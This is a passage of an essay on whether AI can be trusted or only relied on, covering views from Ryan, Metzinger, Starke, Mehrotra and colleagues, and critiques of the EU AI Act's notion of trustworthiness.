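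Mark Ryan would say engineering properties are never enough. In *In AI We Trust* (2020), he sides with the philosophers who think people can rely on machines but not trust them, because AI has no feelings towards us and can't be held responsible for what it does. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made a related complaint about its guidelines for trustworthy AI. Baltes and colleagues recount that he called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using it for "ethics washing", or making a product look ethical without changing it much.

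If Ryan is right that trust in a machine is never appropriate, no amount of engineering can make it so. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because the soldier still has to decide when to follow the AI, and the calculation is the same whether we call the result trust or reliance.

It does matter for deciding whom to trust instead. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* quotes Starke and colleagues, who propose that trust in medical AI can be indirect, placed in the people who develop and regulate it. Those people can have good intentions and take responsibility, so Ryan's objection doesn't apply to them. But they can also deceive, so people need evidence about the developer as well as the system.

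Researchers still mostly study the AI system itself. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2026), Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two major AI ethics conferences and found that the papers often emphasised technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions. They conclude that the meaning of trustworthiness is contested, and that those with the power to define it shape its meaning.

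Regulators have some of that power. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the European Union's AI Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A system with acceptable risks may not deserve everyone's trust, because a regulator weighs its risks and benefits for the whole population, while each person has to consider how it will affect them. The melanoma classifier that was less accurate on dark skin might save enough lives overall for a regulator to approve it, but that wouldn't give a dark-skinned patient a reason to trust it.
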